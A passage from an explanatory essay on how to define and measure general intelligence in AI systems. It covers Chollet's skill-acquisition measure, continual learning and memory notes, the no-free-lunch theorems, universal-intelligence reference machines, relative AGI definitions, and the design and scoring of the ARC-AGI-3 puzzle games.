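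Chollet uses a system that learns to label numbers to illustrate difficulty. The system sees that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true", and the shortest rule that fits is to call every number above zero true. The next number, −0.1, is also true, so the rule fails. A longer program that stored both examples and copied the label of the nearer one would have labeled it correctly.

Suppose two systems learn to spot fraudulent returns at a shop. Both reach a skill of 0.9 on a task with a value of 1 and a difficulty of 0.5. System A starts with priors of 0.1 and needs experience of 0.2, so it scores 0.9 × 0.5 ÷ 0.3 = 1.5. System B's developers have built in many of the rules, and the staff explain most of the others, so it has priors of 0.4 and experience of 0.5 and scores 0.9 × 0.5 ÷ 0.9 = 0.5. The shop would notice no difference between them, but A is three times as intelligent by Chollet's measure.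 The true gap would probably be larger, because the measure calculates difficulty after accounting for what a system starts with. If B's head start cuts the task's difficulty for B to 0.3, its score falls to 0.3.

On Chollet's definition, what a user tells a system counts as experience, so it lowers the system's score. But being told about the finance manager's rule on large refunds would lower a human consultant's score by the same amount. Needing a briefing therefore puts a system behind another solver only if it needs a longer briefing than that solver does to reach the same skill. This is a sensible way to treat private context.

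The formula is of little use for measurement because there is no general method for finding the shortest program that does something. Chollet offers it as a guide for research and says it isn't the one true definition. For practical comparisons, he recommends choosing systems with similar priors and seeing which needs less experience to reach a fixed standard on the same tasks. A person and a language model have very different priors, so his method works worst for the comparison that people most want to make.

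One speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that efficient learning is everything people mean by intelligence, but finds it hard to deny that it is a sign of intelligence. Chen and colleagues raise a sharper objection by comparing chess masters who learned quickly with those who learned slowly, since slow learning doesn't make the resulting skill any worse. They are right about skills a system already has. But a general-purpose problem solver must also handle tasks it hasn't mastered, and a slow learner may not acquire the skill by the time somebody needs it.

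### Tasks that are new to the builders

Developers can prepare a system for a situation it has never encountered if they have encountered it themselves. ANALOGY, a program from the 1960s, solved geometric puzzles of the kind found in intelligence tests. Chollet thinks the developer was the one who solved them, by working out an abstract solution and writing it into the program. He therefore looks for "developer-aware generalization", the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developers have encountered. He reserves "generality" for systems that can do this with entirely new tasks across the whole range of human experience. A robot that passed the coffee test in any kitchen would be one level below generality, because it would have shown this ability only in housework.

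Chollet designed a set of puzzles called ARC to test for this ability. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles involve no language and require only knowledge he believes people are born with, about objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry. He kept 200 puzzles private so developers could not prepare for them. ARC-AGI-3 is a later test in the same series.

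Claude's 2026 counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions fully meets Chollet's requirement of novelty, since nobody at Anthropic or elsewhere knew of one before. Claude does less well on efficiency, because it had trained on far more mathematics than any person could read. But a mathematician with an unsolved problem has no reason to care how much the solver has read. Novelty is therefore the more convincing requirement for judging which problems a system can solve. Efficiency matters most where experience is scarce, as it is in a single workplace.

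### Patel's editors

In a June essay for Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel (2025) says he spent more than a hundred hours trying to get models to tidy his transcripts, pick clips to promote and help him write essays. He rated their work at five out of ten and could not get them to improve. He argues that people are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements as they practise. He thinks this matters more than their raw intelligence.

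Patel compares using a language model to teaching the saxophone by written instructions. A student tries to play and makes a mistake, and the teacher sends her away and writes instructions for the next student, who has never played either. Nobody learns to play, however good the instructions become. Models do learn within a session. When Patel rewrote a model's first few paragraphs and told it what was wrong with them, its next suggestions were good, but it lost what it had learned about his style when the session ended. He continued to pay a person to tidy the transcripts. He guessed that if AI progress stopped that day, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear.

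Much of what Patel's editors know is private context that is hard to supply, because they may never have put it into words. A reader who replied to the essay on Dwarkesh Podcast described a designer who had left, taking with him over a thousand hours of conversations and undocumented insights. The reader expected the designer's replacement to need six to twelve months to become equally productive. This supports Patel's view, but it also shows that human newcomers can be slow.

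In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) used the argument against AI companies, which were paying to train models specifically to use web browsers and build financial models in Excel. If models would soon learn on the job, he reasoned, this training was pointless, and if they wouldn't, then AGI was not close. By AGI he meant something that could fully automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs. His reasoning overlooks that a company may expect models that learn better in a few years and still want a product to sell now. Patel also grants that it makes sense to teach a model once about tools that everybody uses.

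Patel's example of a biologist is more persuasive. She told him at a dinner that her work included looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher there replied that it would be easy to train a model for that. He argues that nobody will build a training programme for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, then another for the next small task there, whereas a new lab assistant can learn all of these tasks from a few corrections. The argument depends on a model needing such a programme. If it could learn from a few dozen of the biologist's corrections, the problem would be making it retain them.

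Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, posted a related reply under the June essay on Dwarkesh Podcast. He thought people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which is roughly what reinforcement learning (training by reward) does to a model. Models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but he considered these differences of degree. He also thought fairly simple retraining would solve Patel's podcasting problems.

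### How a system could keep what it learns

The simplest method is to leave everything in the context window. OpenAI showed with GPT-3 in 2020 that a model can learn from examples in its window without changing its weights, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* (2026) explains. Several companies now offer windows of one to two million tokens. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026), Patel gives the case for this approach before answering it. The argument is that if an employee takes six months to become useful, perhaps a long enough window could hold those six months.

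Another reader on Dwarkesh Podcast supports the idea and suggests treating a whole career as one session, but names three obstacles. Context windows are about a million times too short to hold a software engineer's career. Each token takes more compute to produce as the amount of text before it grows. The first few examples help a great deal, but later ones add less and less.

The first obstacle looks exaggerated. Patel estimates in Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. At that rate, six months of work comes to about two million words, slightly more than the largest context windows hold, and a forty-year career comes to about 160 million. The total would be far higher if it included everything the engineer sees. The diminishing benefit of extra text is a more serious obstacle, because a larger window would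 not fix it.

Notes take up much less space. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, an essay which argues that notes will be enough for most purposes, proposes that a model write two kinds at the end of each task. Short "memories", such as the fact that a company prefers to communicate in German, stay in the context window permanently, and longer documents go into files that the model can search. If half of a million-token window is free for memories, and the model does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of memories about each, the space lasts 50 days. At 1,000 tokens a day in total, it lasts 500. By then a better model will probably be available to take over the notes and shorten them.

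Notes already work to some extent, but to write good ones a model has to judge what a fresh copy of itself won't know and how the copy will react to being told. Existing models often misjudge this. Patel found that Claude Code would often undo a hard-won improvement because its summary of the session had left out the reason for it. Irrelevant notes also cause trouble. Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms* (2026) criticises Claude's memory system for leading it to end an answer about fruit flies by relating it to the user's job search. *Prosaic Continual Learning* suggests training models to take better notes. The training would test how well a fresh copy does with the notes on similar and unrelated tasks, and would penalise length. The plan is reasonable, but the essay presents it as an untested sketch.

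Patel's point about the saxophone would still hold if the notes were better, but how much it matters depends on the job. The finance manager's rule fits in a sentence, and once the model has written it down, any later copy can use it as context. The skill of recognizing macrophages is much harder to write down, so the point matters more there.

Retraining the weights might preserve that kind of skill. But a neural network spreads its knowledge over the same weights that new training changes, so learning one thing can destroy another, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* describes three remedies: mixing old material in with the new, limiting changes to the weights that matter most for earlier skills, and adding capacity for new ones. A popular method called LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra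 ones. The publication Transformer compares this to putting sticky notes in a cookbook, which works for changing a recipe but won't turn the book into a manual on another subject.

Google's Nested Learning, from November 2025, lets some parts of a network change quickly while others stay nearly fixed. Its test model forgot less than standard ones, but it was hundreds of times smaller than a leading commercial model. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that Nested Learning was not a breakthrough. He said a system with human-level learning would have to gather its own training data from new experiences and work out what problem it was trying to solve.

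Even if a model could learn without forgetting, practical problems would remain. A day's work at one firm provides very little data to train on. Separate weights for each user are also expensive to run, because a server is efficient only when thousands of requests share the same weights. Patel estimates in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2026) that a user with private weights could need over a hundred times as much computing per request. A system whose weights keep changing would also be less predictable. Gabe Goodhart of IBM says that people trust current models partly because something that worked yesterday should work today.

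### Whether progress depends on it

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, replied to Patel in *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*. He thinks existing systems are already AGI and that continual learning, as Patel describes it, doesn't matter for AI's current path. Transformer quotes his prediction that larger systems will produce something "indistinguishable from how humans do it, for free". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was also optimistic, saying in August 2025 that his company had some evidence that the problem was easier than it looked. *Prosaic Continual Learning* mentions that he has talked on Patel's podcast about combining long context with good notes.

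The argument resumed in June 2026, when a reader named Nathan, evidently Lambert, commented on Dwarkesh Podcast. He compared the interest in continual learning to spending a career correcting one's weaknesses instead of using one's strengths. Patel agreed that current methods were delivering a great deal of value and that companies were right to pursue them, but said that comparing models with people was still useful because it showed what remained to be done before AGI. Lambert's advice about where to put research money is good, but it has little bearing on whether the systems are general, because a system can be very profitable without learning anything about its customers.

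Patel had conceded part of Lambert's case in the essay they were discussing. He estimated that leading models train on about a million times as many words as a person meets before adulthood, and that teaching each new skill takes hundreds of experts. A company pays for this training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions, so the inefficiency hardly matters for common tasks, but it does matter for work that is too unusual or too local for anyone to prepare a model for it. Another reader objected that the comparison is unfair, since models seem to pick up a new language from material in the context window with less data than people need. If so, models learn efficiently during use despite learning inefficiently in training, and they chiefly lack a way to retain what they learn during use.

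### Continual learning in late 2026

Patel still held this view in August 2026, when he repeated the saxophone comparison in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* and wrote that models can't do whole jobs as competently as people if they have only written notes to carry from one session to the next. He treated continual learning as something still to come. In 2025 he had given even odds that by 2032 models would learn office work as quickly and easily as people do. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic had predicted that a satisfying solution would arrive in 2026, but according to Pathways AI, systems were still relying on text files and increasingly complicated harnesses that summer.

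Several new companies are trying to build AI systems that keep learning. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, and has co-founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from experience. According to Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, another start-up, Engram, wants to train a team's knowledge into a model's weights so that the model knows the company as a long-serving employee would. Both pages come from an investor and describe companies with products to sell, so they are better evidence of what the companies intend to do than of what they have achieved.

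*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, November 2026) compared keeping notes with retraining on a long series of ARC puzzles. Each system faced 25 rules, and each rule came up eight times, with a new grid every time and gaps in which the system might forget it. On every puzzle, the system could ask for up to eight worked examples and make up to eight wrong attempts. It received one penalty point for each example or wrong attempt and 16 for failing the puzzle, so the total measures how much help a system still needs.

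After 200 puzzles, the researchers stopped further learning and ran two tests. One used new grids with the familiar rules, and the other used 100 rules the system had never seen. The table shows how much less some of the systems spent than when they kept nothing from one puzzle to the next. Qwen3.5-9B is a small model, and GLM-5.3 Flash is a stronger one.

| Model and what it kept | Saving on familiar rules | Saving on new rules |
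|---|---|---|
| GLM, its own notes | 12% | 0% |
| GLM, notes with expert guidance on how to keep them | 74% | 7% |
| Qwen, a stored program for each rule | 65% | 3% |
| Qwen, retrained weights | 57% | 29% |

The savings of 12%, 7% and 3% are too small to distinguish from zero. GLM's notes became useful only when people told it to write, check and reuse a program for every rule, and even then the notes helped only with rules it had already seen. Of these methods, only retraining made a model clearly better at unfamiliar puzzles. This supports Patel's claim that notes can't replace practice, though larger models may take better notes than these two.

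But Qwen improved by imitating the replies of GLM, which was reading expert guidance that Qwen never saw. Lenton and colleagues also tried having Qwen learn from rewards and from its own answers, without success. Patel's editors had no stronger editor to copy, and by his account they became very good by noticing a lot of small things for themselves.

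## The view that generality is always relative to a set of problems and helpers

In the Continual-ARC experiment, the small model Qwen improved at unfamiliar puzzles only when it could imitate a stronger model. Judging how well Qwen learns therefore requires deciding whether the stronger model counts as part of it. Some researchers think that, similarly, nobody can say whether any system is a general-purpose problem solver without specifying which problems it will face and what help it will have. Rebecca Johnson was requesting these details when she asked about Astra's tasks, tools and memory.

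### No method wins on every problem

In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready published the "no free lunch" theorems, which concern methods of search. A search problem, in their sense, is a function f that gives a value to each point in a finite set. A method decides which point to look at next from the values it has already seen. Wolpert and Macready proved that any two methods, a and b, do equally well when averaged over every possible function:

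sum over all f of P(v | f, m, a) = sum over all f of P(v | f, m, b)

Here v is any list of values that a method might find after looking at m different points, and P is the probability of finding that list.

An example with three drawers shows why this is true. Each drawer either holds a coin or is empty, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible arrangements. A player opens two drawers and keeps whatever is inside. Two methods both start with drawer 1. The "neighbour" method, which suits a world where adjacent drawers tend to be alike, then opens drawer 2 if drawer 1 held a coin and drawer 3 if it was empty. The "contrary" method makes the opposite choice in each case.

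| Drawers with a coin | Coins found by neighbour method | Coins found by contrary method |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 and 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 8 | 8 |

The totals have to match because, of the four arrangements with a coin in drawer 1, two have a coin in drawer 2 and two have a coin in drawer 3. Finding the first coin therefore gives the player no reason to prefer either drawer, and the same is true after finding nothing. But suppose the player knows that the middle drawer always matches at least one of the others. This rules out two arrangements (a coin in drawer 2 only, and coins in drawers 1 and 3 only). Over the remaining six, the neighbour method finds seven coins and the contrary method finds five. The player could not have learned how the middle drawer behaves by opening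 the first drawer, and had to know it before the game began.

In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) describes a method's expected performance as depending on how well two lists of numbers align. One describes how the method behaves on each possible problem, and the other gives the probability of meeting each problem. He applies this to scientific practice as well. Averaged over all possible worlds, a scientist who tests several theories on fresh data and keeps the least accurate does just as well as one who keeps the most accurate.

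The obvious objection to the no-free-lunch theorem is that real problems don't come evenly from the set of all possible ones. *Social Algorithms* (2018) points out that some methods can beat others once the average no longer covers every problem. According to *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014), the theorem also holds for functions of real numbers only in a few extreme cases of little practical importance.

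Wolpert has a good reply to the first part of this. Showing that real problems are uneven doesn't favour any particular method, because they might be uneven in a way that suits a rival method. And anyone who points to a method's past success assumes that past success is a guide to the future, which is what the perverse scientist denies. This is close to David Hume's problem of justifying induction. But that problem is just as serious for people as for machines, so it gives no reason to think that AI systems are less general than people.

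The theorem also averages almost entirely over problems that nobody has. There are 2^100 rules that answer yes or no in each of 100 cases. Fewer than one in a million of them can be described in under 80 bits, because there are fewer than 2^80 descriptions that short. The rest have very little pattern to find. A shop whose refunds followed such a rule would seem to decide by coin toss which customers to pay promptly and which to pay late, and a consultant couldn't explain its choices.

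The theorem establishes that a solver needs assumptions that fit its problems, but not where those assumptions must come from. A person gets some from evolution and others from experience, while a language model gets many from its training text, such as the assumption that a sudden jump at exactly £200 probably has a cause. The user needs to supply only what is still missing. The theorem therefore rules out a solver for every conceivable problem, but not one that could handle nearly all the problems people actually have.

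### Universal intelligence and its reference machine

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's measure of universal intelligence, described earlier, covers every environment a computer could simulate but gives simpler ones more weight. An environment's weight is 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it, so each extra bit halves the weight. But that length depends on which universal computer runs the program. Legg and Hutter call this computer the reference machine, U.

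Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, justify these weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers, but its next value is 58. On intelligence tests, 10 is the correct answer because it follows from the simpler rule. Legg and Hutter conclude that the no-free-lunch theorem doesn't apply to their measure, since it gives simple environments more weight instead of averaging evenly. They are right about that, but *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects their appeal to Occam's razor.

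Their agent also gets more help than it may seem to. Legg and Hutter considered building a goal into it, but this would have limited each agent to one goal. Explaining the goal in words would have required the agent to know a language. Instead, they had the environment send the agent a number for how good its situation is at every step. The agent never needs a briefing, but few people at work get a score after everything they do. Someone looking into late refunds may wait weeks to find out whether a remedy worked.

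The bigger difficulty is the choice of U. A program that is short in one computer language may be long in another. Legg and Hutter note that changing U changes K by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that lets one machine imitate the other. A few extra bits hardly matter when measuring the complexity of a very long string, but they matter much more in a weight, where a shift of 10 bits makes a difference of a factor of 1,024.

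Suppose that the shortest program for a chess-like world takes 5 bits on machine U and 10 bits on machine W, and that the shortest program for a shop-like world takes 10 bits on U and 5 on W. (Real programs would be much longer.) One agent gets a reward of 1 in the chess world and nothing in the shop, and another gets 1 in the shop and nothing in the chess world. Counting only these two worlds, the chess agent scores 1/32 on U and 1/1,024 on W, and the shop agent's scores are the reverse. The choice of machine therefore determines which agent scores as more intelligent.

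In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that the effect of the reference machine can be arbitrarily large. AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, gets the highest possible score when it and the measure use the same reference machine. Leike and Hutter described an environment where AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever, and any other first action leads to full reward forever. If a new reference machine gives this environment 99.9% of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while every agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. They also showed that, for a suitable machine, an agent that does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

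In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter described AIXI as "completely and essentially uniquely defined". Three years later, he and Leike concluded that it was "a relative theory". The reference machine works like background knowledge, since it determines which worlds an agent expects before it has seen anything. An agent with the wrong expectations may never discover its mistake, because exploring could look too dangerous to try.

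Leike and Hutter admit that these rigged machines are absurd, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a "natural" machine that would exclude them. A designer could require that the machine and some ordinary computer be able to imitate each other with short programs, but then someone has to choose the ordinary computer. Markus Müller tried to avoid that choice by comparing how easily all the machines imitate one another, and found that the calculation has no stable answer. Mathematics alone therefore doesn't rank agents by generality, though sensible choices of machine might still lead to much the same ranking of people, chatbots and pocket calculators.

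A universal ranking might not be very useful anyway. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) observes that agents that start with knowledge of Earth can do better here than an agent prepared for every computable world. For example, people would not want to ride in a car driven by the second kind of agent while it was still learning which world it was in.

### Whether "any problem" means anything

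Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that defining AGI as a system that can solve any problem is either impossible or empty. If "any" has no limits, it includes the halting problem of determining, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop. Turing's 1936 work implies that no program can do this. If "any" covers only a restricted class of problems, Majumdar says, the word adds nothing to the restriction, and the definition just renames competence within that class.

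His alternative is to treat AGI as a relation. He writes AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B), meaning that agent A counts as an AGI relative to four things:

- T, the set of tasks.
- μ, how often each task comes up.
- Π, the way of scoring performance.
- B, a budget of computing, memory, practice, time and calls on outside tools.

The agent must then meet nine conditions, including breadth, learning within a task and doing better with tools than without them. Majumdar sensibly lets the agent interact further with people to refine its goal, but counts that interaction against its budget. The shop's owner could answer questions about the refunds, and each question would use up some of the system's budget, just as a consultant's questions take up her client's time.

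The theorem that gives the paper its name is easy to prove. Take an agent that does well on one task and badly on another, and set the pass mark between the two scores. The agent passes if only the first task comes up and fails if only the second does. Majumdar also claims that arbitrarily small changes in the mix of tasks can stop an agent from being general, but his proof doesn't establish this, because it requires a change larger than the failure rate that the definition allows. If an AGI may fail 5% of its tasks, the proof has to shift more than 5% of the mix onto tasks that the agent can't do. His theorem about robustness has a similar flaw, since its proof works only if the definition allows no failures.

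The word "empty" is also too strong. A restriction such as "problems that people bring to a competent consultant" is broad and informative, and it may be very hard to build anything that satisfies it. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) accept that generality depends on a set of tasks but still consider it a better basis for testing than intelligence. They define a model's generality as its expected performance over a stated mix of tasks. This definition requires no theory of intelligence, and testers can add new tasks as people find new uses for a model.

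The mix of problems can decide which model scores higher. Suppose that model X solves 95% of well-specified mathematics problems and 40% of vague office problems, while model Y solves 70% of each. If four-fifths of the tasks are mathematics, X scores 84% and Y scores 70%. If four-fifths are office problems, X scores 51% and Y still scores 70%. People who disagree about whether AGI has arrived may have similar beliefs about what the models can do but have different mixes of problems in mind.

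Some comparisons hold for any mix of problems. A model that solved 96% of the mathematics and 75% of the office problems would beat both X and Y, but the comparison still requires a list of tasks. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent beats another in this way across all computable environments, because for every agent there is some environment that gives high reward for exactly what it does and low reward for anything else. This is no obstacle within the range of problems that people care about. A capable consultant is more general than a pocket calculator, even if the calculator would do better in some contrived environment.

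### LeCun against Hassabis

The same question caused a public argument between two of the best-known people in AI. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that LeCun, then leaving Meta, told a podcast in December 2025 that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He said the term refers to human intelligence, which is highly specialised. For example, he said people play chess badly compared with computers because they can't hold enough possible moves in memory. In a longer quotation in Fast Company (2025), he said people seem general to themselves because the only problems they know about are the ones they can imagine.

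Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis cited the no-free-lunch theorem and accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree. But he argued that brains and large AI models are approximate Turing machines, and that such a system could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also thought LeCun had drawn the wrong lesson from chess. Hassabis found it remarkable that creatures who evolved to hunt and gather invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747.

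The argument from Turing machines is the weaker part of this reply. Like the comparison with a universal machine discussed earlier, it sets a standard that any laptop with enough memory would meet. It also doesn't justify the step from computing to learning. Although a universal machine can run any program it is given, no single program can learn every computable pattern. An argument like one the philosopher Hilary Putnam used in the 1960s shows why. For any program that always makes a prediction about the next digit in a series of 0s and 1s, a second program can run the first and output the opposite of its prediction. The resulting series is computable, but the first program gets every digit wrong, however long it studies the series.

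In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and a colleague answer Hassabis on other grounds. They argue that even if brains are roughly Turing machines, people have too little memory, time and attention to handle more than a tiny fraction of possible problems. The fraction is certainly tiny. Twenty yes-or-no facts can combine in 1,048,576 ways, so a rule that gives a verdict on every combination may need more than a million separate entries. No one could learn a typical rule of this kind, but no one would want to, because it would have no pattern and no use.

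Goldfeder and colleagues go further and argue that Magnus Carlsen, the leading human chess player, is good at chess only by human standards. This is a fair point about depth, but it does little to show that people lack breadth. Carlsen learned a game that evolution never prepared anyone for, and he could have learned accountancy. Goldfeder and colleagues also mention echolocation as something that animals do much better than people. Yet some blind people learn to find their way by clicking their tongues and listening for echoes, which is a good example of human adaptability.

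In ordinary English, François Chollet's description of human intelligence as "general in a limited sense" is not a contradiction, though some people think it is. A general store doesn't sell everything, and a general practitioner doesn't perform brain surgery. People understand roughly what range "general" covers in each case, and they can argue about whether a particular shop or doctor covers it.

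Goldfeder and colleagues advise building specialised systems. They argue that, with limited resources, a system that has to fold both proteins and laundry will probably fold proteins less well than a specialist. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is a good example in their favour. A good counterexample is Claude, which people also use to write letters and plan businesses, and which helped Levent Alpöge prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. The no-free-lunch theorem can't settle the question, because real tasks often have a lot in common. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share an underlying structure, although it can do harm when they compete.

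They propose replacing AGI with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", meaning a system that can learn to exceed people at anything people do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how fast it acquires new skills, which is close to Chollet's approach. One merit of the proposal is that it treats some tasks as more important than others. But they don't say how to decide which tasks are useful, so a buyer who wanted to apply the definition would still have to supply the list.

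Much of the dispute is therefore about the word "general". Hassabis and LeCun agree that finite systems have to specialise, and neither claimed that AGI had arrived. At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis said that existing systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI (Fortune, 2026). His claim that large AI models are general was about what they could learn in principle. LeCun's later remarks are more relevant to missing context. The Decoder quotes him citing a paraphrase of the psychologist Jean Piaget that defines intelligence as "what you do when you don't know". By that standard, someone testing a model on the shop's refunds should pay most attention to what the model does after it detects that the records don't explain the delay.

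### People and tools as one solver

Hassabis's best examples of human generality, chess and the 747, were also the work of many people. No one could build an airliner alone, and the engineers who built the 747 relied on wind tunnels, drawings and one another. If humanity gets credit for such achievements, it seems odd to test a machine without its usual helpers. The idea that generality is relative to helpers, as well as to problems, is much older than language models.

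The American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider set out this view in his 1960 article *Man-Computer Symbiosis*. He observed that computers of the time solved problems that people had already formulated, and he wanted them to help formulate problems too. He had recorded his own working hours and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He once needed to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech through noise. Every experimenter had measured the noise differently, so it took him several hours to convert the figures and then a few seconds to see the answer.

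Licklider expected people to set the goals, suggest the hypotheses and judge the results, while machines did the routine work in between. In the refunds example, the owner would suspect that the size of the order mattered, and the computer would sort the payments by size. A current model can suggest that hypothesis itself, so the boundary between the human's work and the machine's has moved a long way since 1960. This would not have surprised Licklider much, because he presented the partnership as a stage that might last 10 years or 500, after which machines might do most of the thinking alone.

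The engineer Eric Drexler applied a similar idea to advanced AI in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected general AI to be a growing collection of services, each doing a limited job such as translating, designing or checking, and thought people were wrong to picture it as one agent with a mind of its own. Even if no single service is general, the collection becomes general when it includes a service that develops new ones, because it can then respond to an unfamiliar task by building a service to do it.

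Events have only partly followed this pattern. In August 2026, Claude improved a bound on the zeros of the zeta function with the help of subagents that checked its ideas. This arrangement looks much like a set of services, but one general model can fill most of the roles in such a team, whereas Drexler emphasised specialised components. His account still describes the surrounding software well. An AI system's ability to find out why refunds are late may depend as much on a search tool and a link to the payment company as on the model.

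In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagine two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art. Inga recalls the address from memory. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down everything he needs to remember, looks it up in his notebook. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook is part of Otto's mind because it does the same job for him as Inga's memory does for her. They stress that he always has it with him, can consult it easily and trusts what is written in it.

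If Clark and Chalmers are right, a model's notes can be part of the model in the relevant sense, and it would be unfair to call a system forgetful just because it keeps its memories in a file. It is harder to count the user, here the shop's owner, as part of the system, because the owner is often busy, may not know the answer, and may give a wrong one. The model usually isn't part of the owner's mind either, since the owner ought to check what it writes. Clark and Chalmers allow that one person could play the notebook's role for another, as in a very interdependent couple, but most people and their AI assistants are not yet that interdependent.

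### What each partner contributes

A pair can solve a very wide range of problems even if one member adds almost nothing. A brilliant consultant with a pencil is a general-purpose problem solver, but the pencil contributes little. Assessing a system within a pair therefore requires comparing the pair with the person working alone. Suppose an office manager solves 80 of 100 problems unaided, 82 with one system and 95 with another. Both pairs are general, but the first system added two solutions and the second added 15. These figures also depend on the manager. An expert might gain nothing from either system, while a beginner might gain a great deal or be misled, so experiments that pair people with models need to report who the people were.

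A buyer may care only about how the system performs without a user's help. A firm that wants to run its refunds department overnight needs to know what the system does when nobody is there to correct it, and so does a regulator deciding whether to allow this. For other purposes, a regulator cares about what the system and a user can do together. The risk that someone will misuse a model depends partly on how much it would enable an untrained person to do, and testing the model by itself could badly underestimate that.

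Even "by itself" needs explaining, because a language model can't open a file without a harness. Astra got very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 with two different harnesses, both times without human help. An honest claim of generality would therefore name the harness, the records the system could open and what a person was allowed to tell it. For the shop, the owner could reasonably describe the problem in one sentence, give access to the order system and answer questions but volunteer nothing else. A human consultant could work under the same conditions, so the comparison would be fair.

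## Can a system find the goal and the rules when told neither?

ARC-AGI-3, the set of puzzle games that ARC Prize released in March 2026, gives the player less information than even a one-sentence briefing about late refunds, which at least identifies the problem. The player sees a coloured grid and a few controls, and has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. In March every leading model scored below 1%. In November one scored 100%, but with a harness that some people think gave it too much help.

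### The games and what players are told

Each game takes place on a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. The controls are some combination of five keys, an undo key and a pointer for selecting a cell. Nothing changes between turns, so reaction speed doesn't matter. Each game has several levels, and the first is easy enough to serve as a wordless tutorial.

In a game called cd82, the grid shows a container and, in the top left corner, a picture. One key rotates the container and another pours paint. The player has to realise that the aim is to reproduce the picture by turning the container the right way and then dipping it, as The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* explains. In another game, FT09, clicking on a tile changes its colour. The hidden rule, described in Lehmann and Vahdati's *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026), is that small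 patterned tiles show which neighbours must match a reference colour and which must differ from it. Later levels add controls that change several tiles at once.

To test reasoning rather than knowledge, Henry and colleagues banned letters, numbers, recognisable pictures (such as flowers or keys) and conventions like green for "go". Players need only basic ideas about objects, shapes, gravity and things that pursue goals. The designers kept the games' full names secret because a name could give away the aim. They also tried to make every game new. They considered two games too similar if a single program could solve both and was no more than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

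ARC Prize published 25 of the games and kept 110 hidden. It uses 55 "semi-private" games to test commercial models over the internet, under agreements that the companies won't keep the data, and saves 55 "fully private" ones for its competition. Anyone can study the public games and prepare a system for them, so scores on the hidden games are better evidence. ARC Prize has given conflicting accounts of which are harder: Henry and colleagues say the hidden games are significantly harder than the public ones, but its published testing policy says the public games are harder than the semi-private ones. Scores on different sets are therefore not comparable.

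The instructions to a model are five short sentences. The first two are "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." and the rest explain how to reply. The model therefore gets a goal of a kind, but no specification of what winning consists of. Its input also includes the level it is on, so it can detect when it has done something right.

ARC Prize tested people under similar conditions. It brought 486 members of the public to a testing centre in San Francisco, gave them no instructions about any particular game, and paid them $5 for each one they solved. Ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only the games that at least two of them finished. Of 414 candidates, 135 made it into the final sets. ARC Prize's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two people solved each one, not that a typical person could solve them all.

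### How the scoring works

A system scores well by finishing levels in few actions. For each level, ARC Prize compares the system's actions with a human baseline, roughly the median for the people who finished that level:

level score = (human actions ÷ system's actions)²

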